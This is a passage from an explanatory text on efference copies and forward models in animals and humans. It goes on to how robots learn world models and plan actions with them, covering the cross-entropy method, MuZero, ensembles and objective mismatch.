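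Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's evidence came partly from blowflies. When a fly's surroundings move, it turns to follow them, a reflex that keeps its view stable. When the fly turns by itself, its view also moves, but the reflex does not pull it back. To test whether the fly simply switches the reflex off during voluntary movement, the researchers rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped left and right in its view. Once the fly started to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

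The same subtraction as in the camera example explains the circling. A normal fly that turns 5 degrees left predicts a 5-degree shift to the right and sees one, so subtracting the prediction leaves nothing. A fly whose head is upside down makes the same prediction but sees a 5-degree shift to the left. Subtracting the prediction then leaves a 10-degree shift to the left, and the reflex turns the fly further left to follow this apparent motion. That turn produces more apparent motion, so the fly keeps turning. Sperry saw similar circling in a fish after he rotated one of its eyes and covered the other. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye.

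A fly with reversed vision would circle even without an efference copy, because its reflex would drive it in the wrong direction, so circling alone does not prove that the fly subtracts a prediction. But a normal fly's reflex does not oppose its voluntary turns, as it would without a copy. Together, the circling and the unopposed turns rule out both a reflex that ignores the fly's own commands and a reflex that switches off during movement.

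### When something else moves the agent

Suppose the robot sends no command, but someone knocks the camera 7 degrees to the right. The whole image shifts 7 degrees to the left. The predicted shift is zero, so the subtraction leaves 7 degrees, and by the rule above, the robot would attribute that shift to the scene. The same thing happens when a person presses gently on the side of one eye. The eye moves without a command to its muscles, and the world seems to jump.

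A robot can tell self-caused change from external change by measuring its own movement with a sensor such as a gyroscope. Animals use the balance organs of the inner ear and sensors in the muscles and joints for this. The following table gives the most likely cause of several combinations of signals, assuming the gyroscope is accurate.

| Commanded turn | Turn measured by gyroscope | Shift of the whole image | Likely cause |
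|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5° | 5° | The camera turned and the scene stayed still |
| 5° | 5° | 7° | The camera turned and the scene also moved by 2° |
| 5° | 7° | 7° | The camera overshot, or something pushed it by 2° |
| 0° | 7° | 7° | Something else turned the camera |
| 0° | 0° | 7° | The scene moved |

A robot can determine whether it moved itself or something else moved it by comparing the command with the gyroscope reading. It can then compare the gyroscope reading with the image to determine whether the scene moved. Only the first comparison requires the efference copy of the command, though this copy also arrives earlier than any sensor reading.

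Without a gyroscope, the robot could still use the pattern of motion in the image to judge whether the camera moved. A passing trolley shifts one patch of the image, while a turn of the camera shifts everything together. A sideways push shifts near objects more than distant ones, a pattern that independently moving objects would rarely reproduce. If something knocks the camera once in every thousand frames, but the entire surroundings rotate only once in every million, a uniform shift is a thousand times more likely to come from a knock. This reasoning can fail when a moving object fills the view. For example, passengers on a stationary train can feel that they are moving when the train beside theirs pulls out.

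Experiments on monkeys suggest that brains combine copies of motor commands with feedback from the body. Fukutomi and Carlson describe neurons in the vestibular nucleus, which receives signals from the balance organs, that do not reliably respond to head movements the monkey makes itself. One proposal is that signals from the neck muscles inhibit these neurons only when those signals match what the neck command should have produced. A copy of the command does not seem to silence the neurons directly. Neurons in a nucleus deep in the cerebellum respond to unexpected movements of the head or body. When experimenters loaded the monkey's movements, so that its commands no longer had their usual effects, the responses of neurons there changed gradually from trial to trial, as expected if the monkey was relearning the prediction. Requarth, Kaifosh and Sawtell (2014), in *A Role for Mixed Corollary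 Discharge and Proprioceptive Signals*, studied how electric fish could use both motor copies and feedback from the body to predict the effects of movement.

Sensory feedback also makes efference copies harder to identify, because it can have the same effect. Some fibres in a crayfish's optic nerve stop responding to moving objects while the crayfish moves its eyes. They also stop when an experimenter moves the eyes, even though there is then no command to copy, so feedback could explain both cases. To show that a copy is responsible, experimenters have to prevent the movement without removing the command.

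### A gate in crickets and a prediction in fish

A male cricket sings by rubbing its wings together, and close up its song exceeds 100 decibels. Without some protection, the cricket would deafen itself to other sounds. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from its auditory neurons and found inhibition in time with the wing movements. The inhibition persisted when they removed one wing to silence the song, and also when they cut the motor nerves and all the sensory nerves except the auditory ones, which left only the nervous system's commands to sing as its possible source.

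*The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (Poulet and Hedwig, 2006) traced the inhibition to a single type of interneuron, a nerve cell that connects other nerve cells. Stimulating this cell weakened the auditory neurons' responses, and silencing it during song removed the inhibition. The cell played no part in producing the song. Its branches run through the whole central nervous system, but it does not appear to inhibit the neurons that detect air movement. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* reports that those neurons are inhibited earlier in the wing cycle, before this cell fires, and that stimulating the cell had no effect on them. A second pathway must therefore carry the signal to the wind-sensitive neurons.

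The cricket's circuit resembles a gate more than a forward model. It turns hearing down during each pulse of the cricket's own song, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it predicts what the song will sound like. Gating works here because the pulses are short and the cricket can listen in the gaps. It would leave an animal insensitive for too long if the animal's own signals produced a long disturbance.

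African mormyrid fish have this problem. They emit brief electric pulses to sense nearby objects and to communicate, and they also detect the weak electric fields of prey. Each pulse makes the receptors that detect prey keep responding for about 200 milliseconds. In the pathway for communication, the fish blocks its response to its own pulse, much as the cricket does. In the pathway for prey, it learns a negative image, which is a signal with the same shape as the expected response but the opposite sign.

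Suppose a fish's own pulse raises a neuron's firing by 6 spikes per second after 20 milliseconds and lowers it by 4 after 60. Adding the negative image, −6 and then +4, cancels this response. If prey adds 1 spike per second at 60 milliseconds, the neuron's output rises by 1 and the fish can detect the prey. A gate that stayed closed for the whole response would also have blocked the prey's signal.

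Curtis Bell demonstrated this learning by paralysing fish so that they could no longer emit pulses. Their brains still sent the command to emit a pulse, which he could record near the tail, and he delivered an artificial pulse each time. The neurons responded strongly at first, but much less after several minutes. When he stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, with an inverted version of their original response. This inverted response gradually faded. Feedback from movement could not have produced it, because the fish were paralysed.

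The learning rule weakens inputs that arrive just before the neuron fires a certain kind of spike and strengthens those that arrive afterwards. If the pulse makes the neuron fire too much at 20 milliseconds, the inputs active at that moment weaken until the excess is gone. This requires inputs throughout the response, but the command copy is brief. Granule cells, small neurons like those in the cerebellum, supply these inputs by responding to the copy at different delays. Kennedy and colleagues modeled this idea in 2014, using recordings from the cells that feed the granule cells.

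Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, extended the model to a harder case. A resting fish emits 1 to 5 pulses per second, but a hunting fish can emit up to 60, so the responses to successive pulses overlap. They trained paralysed fish at 10 pulses per second for 10 to 20 minutes, then tested them at 10, 40 and 60. The remaining response had 34%, 48% and 63% of its original power, respectively. Fish trained at all three rates had similar results (36%, 49% and 61%), so learning at the low rate carried over almost completely to the higher ones. The cancellation was only partial, though. Even at 10 pulses per second, the remaining response had 58% of its original amplitude, since power is proportional to the square of amplitude.

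The original model, with about 20,000 simulated granule cells, failed this test because, after training at 10 pulses per second, it cancelled far too much at 60. Making the learned connections decay towards a baseline in 10 seconds instead of 1,000 improved the result, but the model still did not match the real neurons. Recordings then showed that real granule cells, unlike the simulated ones, hardly add up their responses to rapid commands.

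These fish have a forward model in the strict sense, because it turns a command into a learned prediction of the command's sensory effect. In Bell's experiment the prediction depended only on the command, but outside the laboratory it also has to depend on the situation, because objects and surfaces near the fish alter the electric field. Wallach and Sawtell, in *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, recorded from swimming fish and found that they cancelled movement-related input effectively, even though that input varied strongly with the nearby environment. The fish's body changes too, and recent work described in Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies* traced adjustments in the timing of the command copy to a single nucleus in the brain.

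Self-caused input can also carry useful information. When the fish uses its pulse to sense an object, it needs to detect how the object distorts that pulse. The pathway for this purpose uses a corollary discharge to strengthen responses between 6 and 11 milliseconds after the command, and it also cancels the predictable part of those responses. *Electric Fish* explains that this subtraction leaves nothing when the surroundings are empty, so any remaining signal indicates that something is there. That signal depends on both the fish's action and the world, so an input can be both self-caused and external.

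### Touching oneself through a robot

People find it hard to tickle themselves. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-Temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-Produced Stimuli*, tested whether prediction was the reason. Participants moved one robot arm with their left hand, and a second robot reproduced the movement as a touch on their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch delivered by the robot without their movement. This reduction is called sensory attenuation.

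The researchers used the robots to gradually reduce the match between the participants' hand movements and the touch they felt. They delayed the touch by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or rotated its direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees relative to the hand's movement. The touch felt more ticklish as the delay or rotation increased. A general numbing of touch during movement would not explain this pattern, because the participants made the same kind of movement throughout. The pattern suggests that attenuation depends on a prediction of the touch's specific timing and direction.

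The comparison with the robot's unaided touch is harder to interpret. Someone who causes a touch also knows when it will come, and people rate external stimuli as weaker when they can predict their onset. Some of the difference may therefore come from predictable timing, whatever makes it predictable. An experiment needs an external touch with equally predictable timing to isolate the contribution of the efference copy.

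*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) measured attenuation in units of force. Six pairs took turns pressing on each other's left index finger through a lever. A motor started the exchange at 0.25 newtons, and the researchers told each participant to press as hard as the other had just pressed. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn. Each person apparently felt their own press as weaker than it was and pressed harder to compensate.

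In a second experiment, a motor rather than another person pressed on a participant's finger, and the participant then reproduced the force. Participants used too much force when they pressed on that finger directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. The joystick press was also self-produced and predictable, but a small movement of a joystick does not normally cause pressure on one's own finger. This favours an explanation based on a forward model of the body's usual mechanics over one based only on knowing that a press is coming.

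### Whether prediction weakens or sharpens perception

Research on perception outside motor control often finds the opposite effect. People tend to detect a faint or ambiguous stimulus more easily when they expect it. In *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox* (2020), the psychologists Clare Press, Peter Kok and Daniel Yon describe this conflict. On cancellation accounts, the brain suppresses what it predicted so that surprising events stand out. On sharpening accounts, it suppresses activity that does not fit the prediction, so the expected event becomes clearer.

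A weaker overall brain response is consistent with both cancellation and sharpening. Suppose a touch produces a response of 10 in neurons tuned to it and 4 in neurons tuned to a different touch. If the touch is predicted, cancellation might reduce the first response to 6, while sharpening might reduce the second to 0. The total falls from 14 to 10 in each case, but cancellation makes the predicted touch harder to distinguish from the other touch, while sharpening makes it easier. To decide between the two accounts, researchers have to measure the pattern of activity across neurons, or test both how well people distinguish stimuli and how intense the stimuli feel.

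Press and her colleagues suggest that perception first favours what the person expects, which is usually right, and that a later process strengthens the input if it is surprising enough to suggest that the prediction was wrong. Experiments that record only one rating after each trial cannot test this proposal, because it concerns the timing of the two processes.

The two effects are compatible in engineering terms, since a Kalman filter computes both the difference between its prediction and the sensor reading and a more precise estimate of the present state. A brain might use the difference to detect outside events and the estimate to perceive the present state. If so, the force experiments would suggest that people's judgments of how hard they are pressing depend partly on the difference. They would not show that all self-caused sensation is weak or that the brain discards it.

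### Learning the split in machines

A robot with an accurate forward model can subtract the sensory changes it predicts from its own actions in the same way. *Predicting visual stimuli from self-induced actions* (Ruesch, Ferreira and Bernardino, 2012) describes an adaptive model of a corollary discharge circuit for an agent that does not know how its light sensors are arranged. The agent learns to predict what it will sense when it acts, using its designers' assumption that the sensors move together as a rigid group.

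Some robots have used the match between commands and visible motion to recognise themselves. In work published in 2009, Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati had a humanoid robot called Nico compare three explanations, supplied by its designers, for anything that moved in its view: the robot itself, another animate being, or an inanimate object. Nico learned from its own movements how its motor activity related to visible motion, and could then classify its reflection in a mirror as itself. It checked whether the motion it saw coincided in time with its motor activity, so it would have difficulty classifying a person who copied its movements promptly enough.

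World models raise a related problem, because much of what a camera records is unrelated to the robot's actions. Two systems from 2022 divided the latent state to separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't. *Iso-Dream*, by Minting Pan and colleagues, has one branch that receives the agent's actions and another that does not. During training, an inverse model learns to recover the action from successive states of the first branch, which encourages that branch to represent the effects of actions. The agent can also run the second branch ahead to predict, for example, where other cars will be, and use the prediction to choose an action.

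*Denoised MDPs*, by Tongzhou Wang and colleagues, also separates factors that affect reward from those that don't. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. The method keeps only the factors that are both controllable and relevant to reward. It can ignore an uncontrollable factor that affects reward if that factor's contribution is added to the rest of the reward and the factor does not influence anything the agent controls. For example, it could ignore sunshine that earns a solar-powered robot a bonus wherever it goes, but not a car that might hit the robot.

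In both systems, the designers supply the categories and the network learns what belongs in each. Unless the agent varies its actions, the branch without action inputs can learn to predict the agent's own movements. Jordan and Jacobs noticed the same kind of problem with their pole-balancing system.

Controllability also differs from the distinction between body and surroundings. A robot can control a cup by pushing it, even though the cup is not part of its body, and a sudden shove can move the robot's arm without the robot controlling the motion. A world model could therefore separate controllable from uncontrollable change without representing where the robot ends.

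### Supplying the robot's motion

*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the robot's own motion from changes in the rest of the scene. It points out that a video model conditioned on robot commands has to learn both how the commands move the robot and how the scene responds. Engineers usually know the first already, so the paper's system, RoFacto, runs the commands through a simulation of the robot's controller and joints with no objects present. It then renders the resulting motion from the camera's viewpoint, using a file that specifies the robot's shape and joints. A video network receives these images with the initial scene and predicts what the camera will see.

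The design thus separates the robot from the scene, and the network learns only the response, including how contact changes the robot's motion. For example, if the controller tells a gripper to close completely around a cup, the simulated gripper closes all the way because it has nothing to grip, and the network has to predict that the real one will stop at the cup. If the researchers had drawn the motion from recordings of the real gripper, the pictures would have revealed that a cup was in the way, but a robot doesn't have such recordings before it acts.

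Kim and colleagues compared RoFacto with a network that received the same simulated motion as a list of numbers. They measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where an increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared pixel error. RoFacto scored 21.87 against the other network's 18.57 on videos of a real robot arm, and 24.61 against 17.67 on a simulated humanoid. On the real videos, it also scored higher outside the robot's outline, 23.71 against 20.87, so its advantage did not come only from drawing the robot well.

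Both networks received the simulated motion, so these gains come from presenting it as pictures. In a separate test, simulating the controller gave a much smaller gain, from 21.34 with pictures drawn from the raw commands to 21.76 with pictures of the simulated motion. Most of the measured improvement therefore comes from showing the network where the robot will be in the image.

Drawing the robot also makes it easier to change bodies. On one unfamiliar combination of arm and gripper, RoFacto scored 22.77 without further training, compared with 17.33 for the network that received numbers. Unlike robots that learn models of their own bodies from experience, RoFacto requires someone to provide an accurate description of the robot's shape, a calibrated camera and a model of the controller.

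Better video did not always lead to much better prediction of task success. An automatic judge classified each predicted video as showing the robot succeeding or failing at its task. On the humanoid tasks, it was correct 75% of the time with RoFacto's videos and 70.6% with the alternative's. On a simulated arm, where guessing would give 50%, it was correct 66% of the time with RoFacto's videos and 49% with the alternative's. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a robot could use the predictions to choose better actions.

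RoFacto's division also differs from von Holst and Mittelstaedt's. When the gripper pushes a cup, the cup's movement belongs to the scene, but the resulting change in the image is reafference because the robot's command caused it. To find exafference, a robot would have to compare the whole predicted video, cup included, with what its camera then recorded. It could detect a shove by comparing its predicted joint angles with the measured ones. RoFacto makes neither comparison, because it predicts a video before the robot moves and takes no later sensor readings as input.

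## Planning actions with a learned model

An agent can use a forward model to choose its actions as well as to interpret its sensations. To do this, it also needs a way to propose actions and a way to score the outcomes that the model predicts. Robots often combine these through model predictive control, a method that engineers were already using in industrial plants in the 1970s. At every time step, the controller goes through the same loop:

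1. Estimate the present state from the latest observation.
2. Propose many sequences of actions, each covering a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.
3. Run each sequence through the forward model, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next. This chain of predictions is a rollout.
4. Score each rollout, for example by adding up the predicted rewards or by measuring how far the last predicted state is from the goal.
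5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, discard the rest, observe the result and begin again.

The controller discards the remaining actions because the next observation allows a better plan. If someone moves the cup, or if the first action did not have the predicted effect, the new plan starts from what actually happened. A user can also give the robot a new goal by changing the score in step 4, without retraining the model. Planning requires more computation at the moment of acting than a trained policy, which outputs an action directly.

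The planning horizon, the number of steps a planner looks ahead, also affects which plans it can find. A planner that looks three steps ahead will not carry a cup around an obstacle if the detour takes five steps and begins by moving away from the goal. But with ten possible actions at each step, there are 1,000 three-step sequences and 10 billion ten-step sequences, which is too many for a planner to try.

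### The cross-entropy method

The simplest method is to propose action sequences at random, but most of them are useless. The cross-entropy method improves the proposals over several rounds. It samples sequences from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to the best-scoring ones, and repeats.

Suppose the slipping cart is at 0 m, its target is at 0.4 m, and its model has the correct gain of 0.8. The planner plans one step ahead and draws six commands from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

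| Command (m) | Predicted position (m) | Distance from target (m) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −0.88 | 1.28 |
| −0.4 | −0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The best three commands are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.29, so the next six samples will fall much closer to the right command of 0.5 m. For longer sequences, the planner keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each number in each action. The planner requires no formula for the inverse model, because it only runs the forward model and scores the results.

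The method can work poorly when there are two good options. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the best samples may include both, and their mean may lead straight into the obstacle. Networks that learn an inverse model by averaging examples have the same problem. Further rounds usually settle on one side, but not necessarily the better one.

### Tree search in MuZero

Games such as chess suit tree search because they offer a limited number of moves at each turn. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses tree search with a learned model. It has three networks. The first converts the observation into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward, replacing the supplied game rules that AlphaGo used. The third takes any latent state and predicts its value, which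 is the total reward to expect from there on, and a policy, which indicates the moves that are probably worth trying.

MuZero's search builds a tree of possible moves from the current latent state. On each pass it follows moves that have a high estimated value, or that have a high probability under the policy and have rarely been tried, until it reaches an unexplored point. The model predicts the latent state there and its value, and the search uses that value to update its estimates for all the moves that led to it. After many passes (800 per move in the board games), MuZero chooses a move mainly by how often the search tried each first move.

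The cross-entropy method scores each action sequence separately, even when several begin with the same actions. Tree search reuses the computation for shared beginnings and devotes more computation to promising branches. The predicted value also estimates the rewards that come after the end of the search, so a short search can still account for distant consequences.

Like AlphaGo, MuZero plans without a body. Its model predicts rewards, values and policies several steps ahead, and training makes these predictions match the rewards received, the later outcomes and the moves that the search preferred. The model is not trained to reconstruct the board or screen, so its latent state can omit anything that does not affect these predictions, such as the color of the background. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero had been given the rules. It also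 set a new record across 57 Atari games.

### How errors compound

MuZero could play itself millions of times, but a robot usually has to plan with a model trained on much less data. Suppose the cart's model has learned a gain of 0.9 when the true gain is 0.8. For a command of 0.5 m, it predicts a movement of 0.45 m, but the cart moves 0.40 m. If the controller sends ten such commands without taking a reading, the model predicts 4.5 m of travel and the cart travels 4.0 m, an error of 0.5 m. If the controller reads the cart's position and replans after every step, each rollout starts from the true position, and the next step's prediction is off by only 0.05 m.

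Replanning also gets the cart to its target despite the bad model. Suppose the target is at 4.5 m and no command can exceed 0.5 m. A ten-step plan carried out without replanning stops at 4.0 m, half a metre short. A controller that replans is also at 4.0 m after ten steps, but it can then send two more commands, of 0.5 m and 0.11 m, which leave the cart about 1 cm from the target.

The cart's errors add up because its movement does not depend on its position. In some other systems, an error in one predicted state causes a larger error in the next. Suppose any error in the predicted tilt of a falling pole grows by 20% per step, and each prediction adds a new error of 0.05 degrees. After ten steps the error is about 1.3 degrees, compared with 0.5 degrees if the errors only added up. If the system instead halved errors at each step, the total would never exceed 0.1 degrees. A neural network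 has a further problem, because after a few wrong predictions it may be working from a state unlike any in its training data.

In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps a real robot arm to observe the scene again during a task. The robot collected its own training data by moving at random among hundreds of objects. Given the current camera image and a sequence of actions, a network learned to predict future images by estimating how each pixel would move. A user then marked a point on an object and its destination, and the robot used the cross-entropy method to search for actions that would move it there.

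On pushes of 15 cm, the robot succeeded 83% of the time whether it located the object in each new image or relied on the model's prediction of where the object had gone. On pushes of 30 cm, it succeeded 66% of the time when a trained network located the object in each new image, 45% when an off-the-shelf tracker did, and 20% when it relied on prediction. The predictions were good enough for short pushes, but success on long ones depended heavily on how well the robot located the object in new images.

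The system also used one model for 16 tasks, ten that involved pushing and grasping objects and six that involved folding cloth. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 18.75% for a hand-written routine that grasped the object and carried it to the goal. Neither method tracked the object in this comparison. The success criterion was fairly lenient, since the object only had to end up within about 7.5 cm of the goal.

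### Searching for the model's mistakes

A learned model's prediction errors compound even when actions are chosen arbitrarily. Planning adds another problem, model exploitation. A planner picks the action sequence with the highest predicted score, and that score can be high because the sequence is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 action sequences that would all earn a reward of 10, using a model whose estimates have independent errors with a typical size of 1. The highest estimate will be about 13.2 on average, compared with about 11.5 for only ten sequences. The larger search increases the overestimate without finding a better sequence. The cross-entropy method can make this worse because each round draws more samples from the region where the last round's scores were highest.

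One remedy is to keep the search close to the training data. Ebert and colleagues did this by rejecting any sampled action outside its range. This would stop a planner from commanding the cart to move 5 m in one step if the training data only contained commands of up to 0.5 m. But actions within that range can still lead to states the training data doesn't cover. The choice of score also matters. When the score was the pixel-by-pixel difference from a picture of the goal, the planner often matched the position of the large robot arm but not that of the small object it was meant to move.

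Another remedy is to train several models and compare them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) does this with a system called PETS, which has five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the recorded transitions. Each network predicts a distribution over next states, which allows for randomness in the world. Disagreement among the networks instead reflects uncertainty from a lack of data, which should shrink as the agent learns more.

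To score an action sequence, PETS simulates 20 copies of the current state, called particles. It samples each particle's next state from the prediction of one of the networks, then averages the reward over all the particles. PETS has no trained policy and instead uses the cross-entropy method to improve the sequences based on their scores.

On four simulated control tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it needed 125 times less experience than PPO and 8 times less than Soft Actor-Critic, another model-free method. A single network that made one definite prediction performed worst of the models compared. The method of carrying uncertainty from step to step mattered less than whether the model represented uncertainty at all.

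Averaging helps because a sequence must score well under several models. In the example above, averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the top estimate from 13.2 to about 11.4. But two very high estimates can still outweigh the other three. Suppose five models score one sequence 8, 8, 7, 8 and 9, and another 20, 3, 4, 18 and 5. The averages are 8 and 10, so the planner chooses the second. A disagreement penalty subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from each average. If the multiple is one, the scores become about 7.4 and 2.6, and the planner chooses the first.

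A penalty also hinders learning, because it steers the agent away from the actions it would learn most from. And the models can agree but still be wrong. If none of the training data includes a wet floor, all five models may predict with high confidence that the cart will grip it.

*EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models to choose among actions proposed by an existing robot policy. The policy, a vision-language-action model, proposes five actions, and three separately trained models predict the result of each. The system then chooses an action using the models' scores, how much the models disagree, and a learned comparison with the policy's first proposal. The training data for the three models comes from carrying out different actions from matched starting states, which separates the effect of the action from the effect of the situation.

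Success rates rose slightly, from 76.28% to 78.64% on one set of simulated tasks, from 33.94% to 36.83% on a second, and from 77.10% to 77.90% on a third. Choosing from five proposals leaves little room to exploit the models' mistakes, but it rules out any action the policy did not propose. The three models learned from the same data and used the same visual encoder, so they probably share some mistakes that measuring their disagreement cannot detect.

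### When better prediction gives worse control

A model with a lower average error can be worse for a particular task, even when the planner does not exploit the model's errors. For example, suppose a cart has to stop precisely at a dock. One model is wrong by 20 cm near the dock and 1 cm everywhere else. Another is wrong by 0.5 cm near the dock and 5 cm everywhere else. If 1% of the test data comes from near the dock, the first model has an average error of 1.2 cm and the second nearly 5 cm, but the second is much better for docking.

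Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is trained to predict recorded transitions, but planning requires it to rank actions correctly in the situations that matter. The team trained 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, and planned with each. Models that predicted expert runs more accurately tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data covering the whole range of states and actions had no clear relation to reward.

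The researchers then deliberately altered one model whose plans had earned a reward of 176 on the pole-balancing task. They used an optimisation procedure to adjust only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the measure of predictive accuracy improved slightly. The plans looked much the same except at one moment, when a small change in the model led to a damaging action. The result proves that a model with a good accuracy score can still lead to bad control. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, since the researchers had to search for one.

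One partial remedy was to give more weight in training to transitions close to an expert's path. This helped when there was little data. But models trained only on points very near the path did worse, because they predicted poorly when the planner strayed from it. The remedy also requires knowing a good path in advance, which the planner is usually meant to find.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) sorted the remedies into categories in their survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. MuZero can be seen as a fairly radical remedy, because it trains the model to predict only what the search uses. But such a model may be of little use once the goal changes. If the color of a box never affected the reward, nothing in training encouraged the latent state to record it, and the latent state would lack the information needed to follow a later instruction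 to fetch the red box.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model that fits only the states its own policy visits may be acceptable for a single fixed task, but that this limitation becomes critical when the environment changes. Hou and colleagues hold that how well a robot's model predicts matters only insofar as the predictions are useful for action. This seems right, but designers often don't know which actions a robot will need, and in those cases broad accuracy is a reasonable hedge.

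### V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms

A compromise is to predict a rich representation of the scene rather than every pixel. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latent representation of hidden parts of each video. The network can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. It could make the task trivial by giving every video the same representation. To help prevent this collapse, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. *World Models* describes the approach as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

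At this stage the network takes no actions as input, so it is a world model but not a forward model. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. This network takes the representation of the current image, the gripper's position and an action, and predicts the representation of the image a quarter of a second later. Training also included two-step rollouts, so that the network learned to continue from its own imperfect predictions.

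A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the goal. The planner encodes the picture and uses the cross-entropy method to find the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal in the latent space. The robot carries out that action, takes a new picture and replans. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the training data.

They also applied the test for a forward model described earlier, keeping one starting image fixed and varying the action. The correct movement was 10 cm along one axis, but the model gave the best score to a movement of about 5 cm in the same direction. Replanning can correct this underestimate.

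They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation on a much larger collection of robot recordings. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
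| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for robots in unfamiliar rooms, but the samples are small. Picking up and placing the box also succeeded more often than grasping it alone, which is odd because the longer task includes grasping. For the pick-and-place tasks, people did the long-range planning by supplying two pictures as intermediate goals, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner switched between goals after fixed numbers of steps.

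In one laboratory, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model that they had adapted to take the robot's actions as input. Both Cosmos and V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one step ahead. To choose each action, V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, while Cosmos evaluated 800 in four minutes, so V-JEPA 2-AC made each prediction about 150 times faster. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at picking up and placing the cup 80% of the time and the box 50% of the time, while Cosmos never succeeded with either object. The comparison shows the practical advantage of latent prediction, but it doesn't show which model predicts better, because Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from.

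Even 16 seconds per step is slow, since a pick-and-place task of 18 steps then takes nearly five minutes of planning. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model could not reliably infer which direction in the image corresponded to a given command. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one.

### Planning with fewer candidates

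Newer planners try to reduce the number of rollouts by making better proposals. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and responds in text, to propose a movement. A world model then generates video of what would happen, and the vision-language model judges the result. Like RoFacto, the world model receives the robot's future motion as pictures rather than as a list of numbers.

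Suppose the robot has to put a can in a basket. The vision-language model proposes a position for the gripper, and the predicted video shows the can hitting the basket's rim. The vision-language model then raises the target position. Next, the planner predicts the outcomes of several positions near the corrected one, and the vision-language model picks the best. If a trained grasping policy is available, the planner can also predict the result of letting that policy take over from each position.

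Adding the world model's predicted video to the planner raised its success rate from 42% to 72% on simulated tasks that joined two familiar tasks. With the objects in new places, the success rate rose from 37.7% to 82%. On two new tasks with a real arm, it rose from 10% to 65% over 40 trials. The researchers had adapted the world model for the real tasks using ten failed attempts at one of them and no expert demonstrations.

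They also tested an older planner that relied on broader sampling, giving it perfect predictions from the simulator and 16 candidates per decision. It succeeded on 46% of the joined tasks and 50% of those with moved objects. World Action Planner, using its own imperfect model and six candidates, succeeded on 72% and 82%. On two new simulated tasks, their success rates were nearly equal, at 76% and 78%. The researchers report that planners like the older one often repeat the same mistake across many samples.

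Their mathematical analysis supports keeping the search small. With N candidates spread over a d-dimensional space, the gap between neighbouring candidates shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving the gap in three dimensions takes eight times as many candidates. Adding candidates also does not reduce errors in the world model or in the vision-language model's judgment.

Another result compares planning with imitation when there are many tasks in the same surroundings. In a simplified setting with a finite number of states and known rewards, the planner's shortfall from the best possible performance falls roughly as 1/√K after K training episodes, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there are sets of tasks on which the average shortfall is proportional to the number of tasks divided by K, up to a maximum. The difference arises because the planner can use every recorded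 movement to learn the dynamics that all the tasks share, whereas the imitator learns about only one task from each demonstration. But 1/K falls faster than 1/√K, so planning has this advantage only when there are enough tasks. The planner must also be able to judge success at tasks it has never seen, and World Action Planner uses the vision-language model for this.

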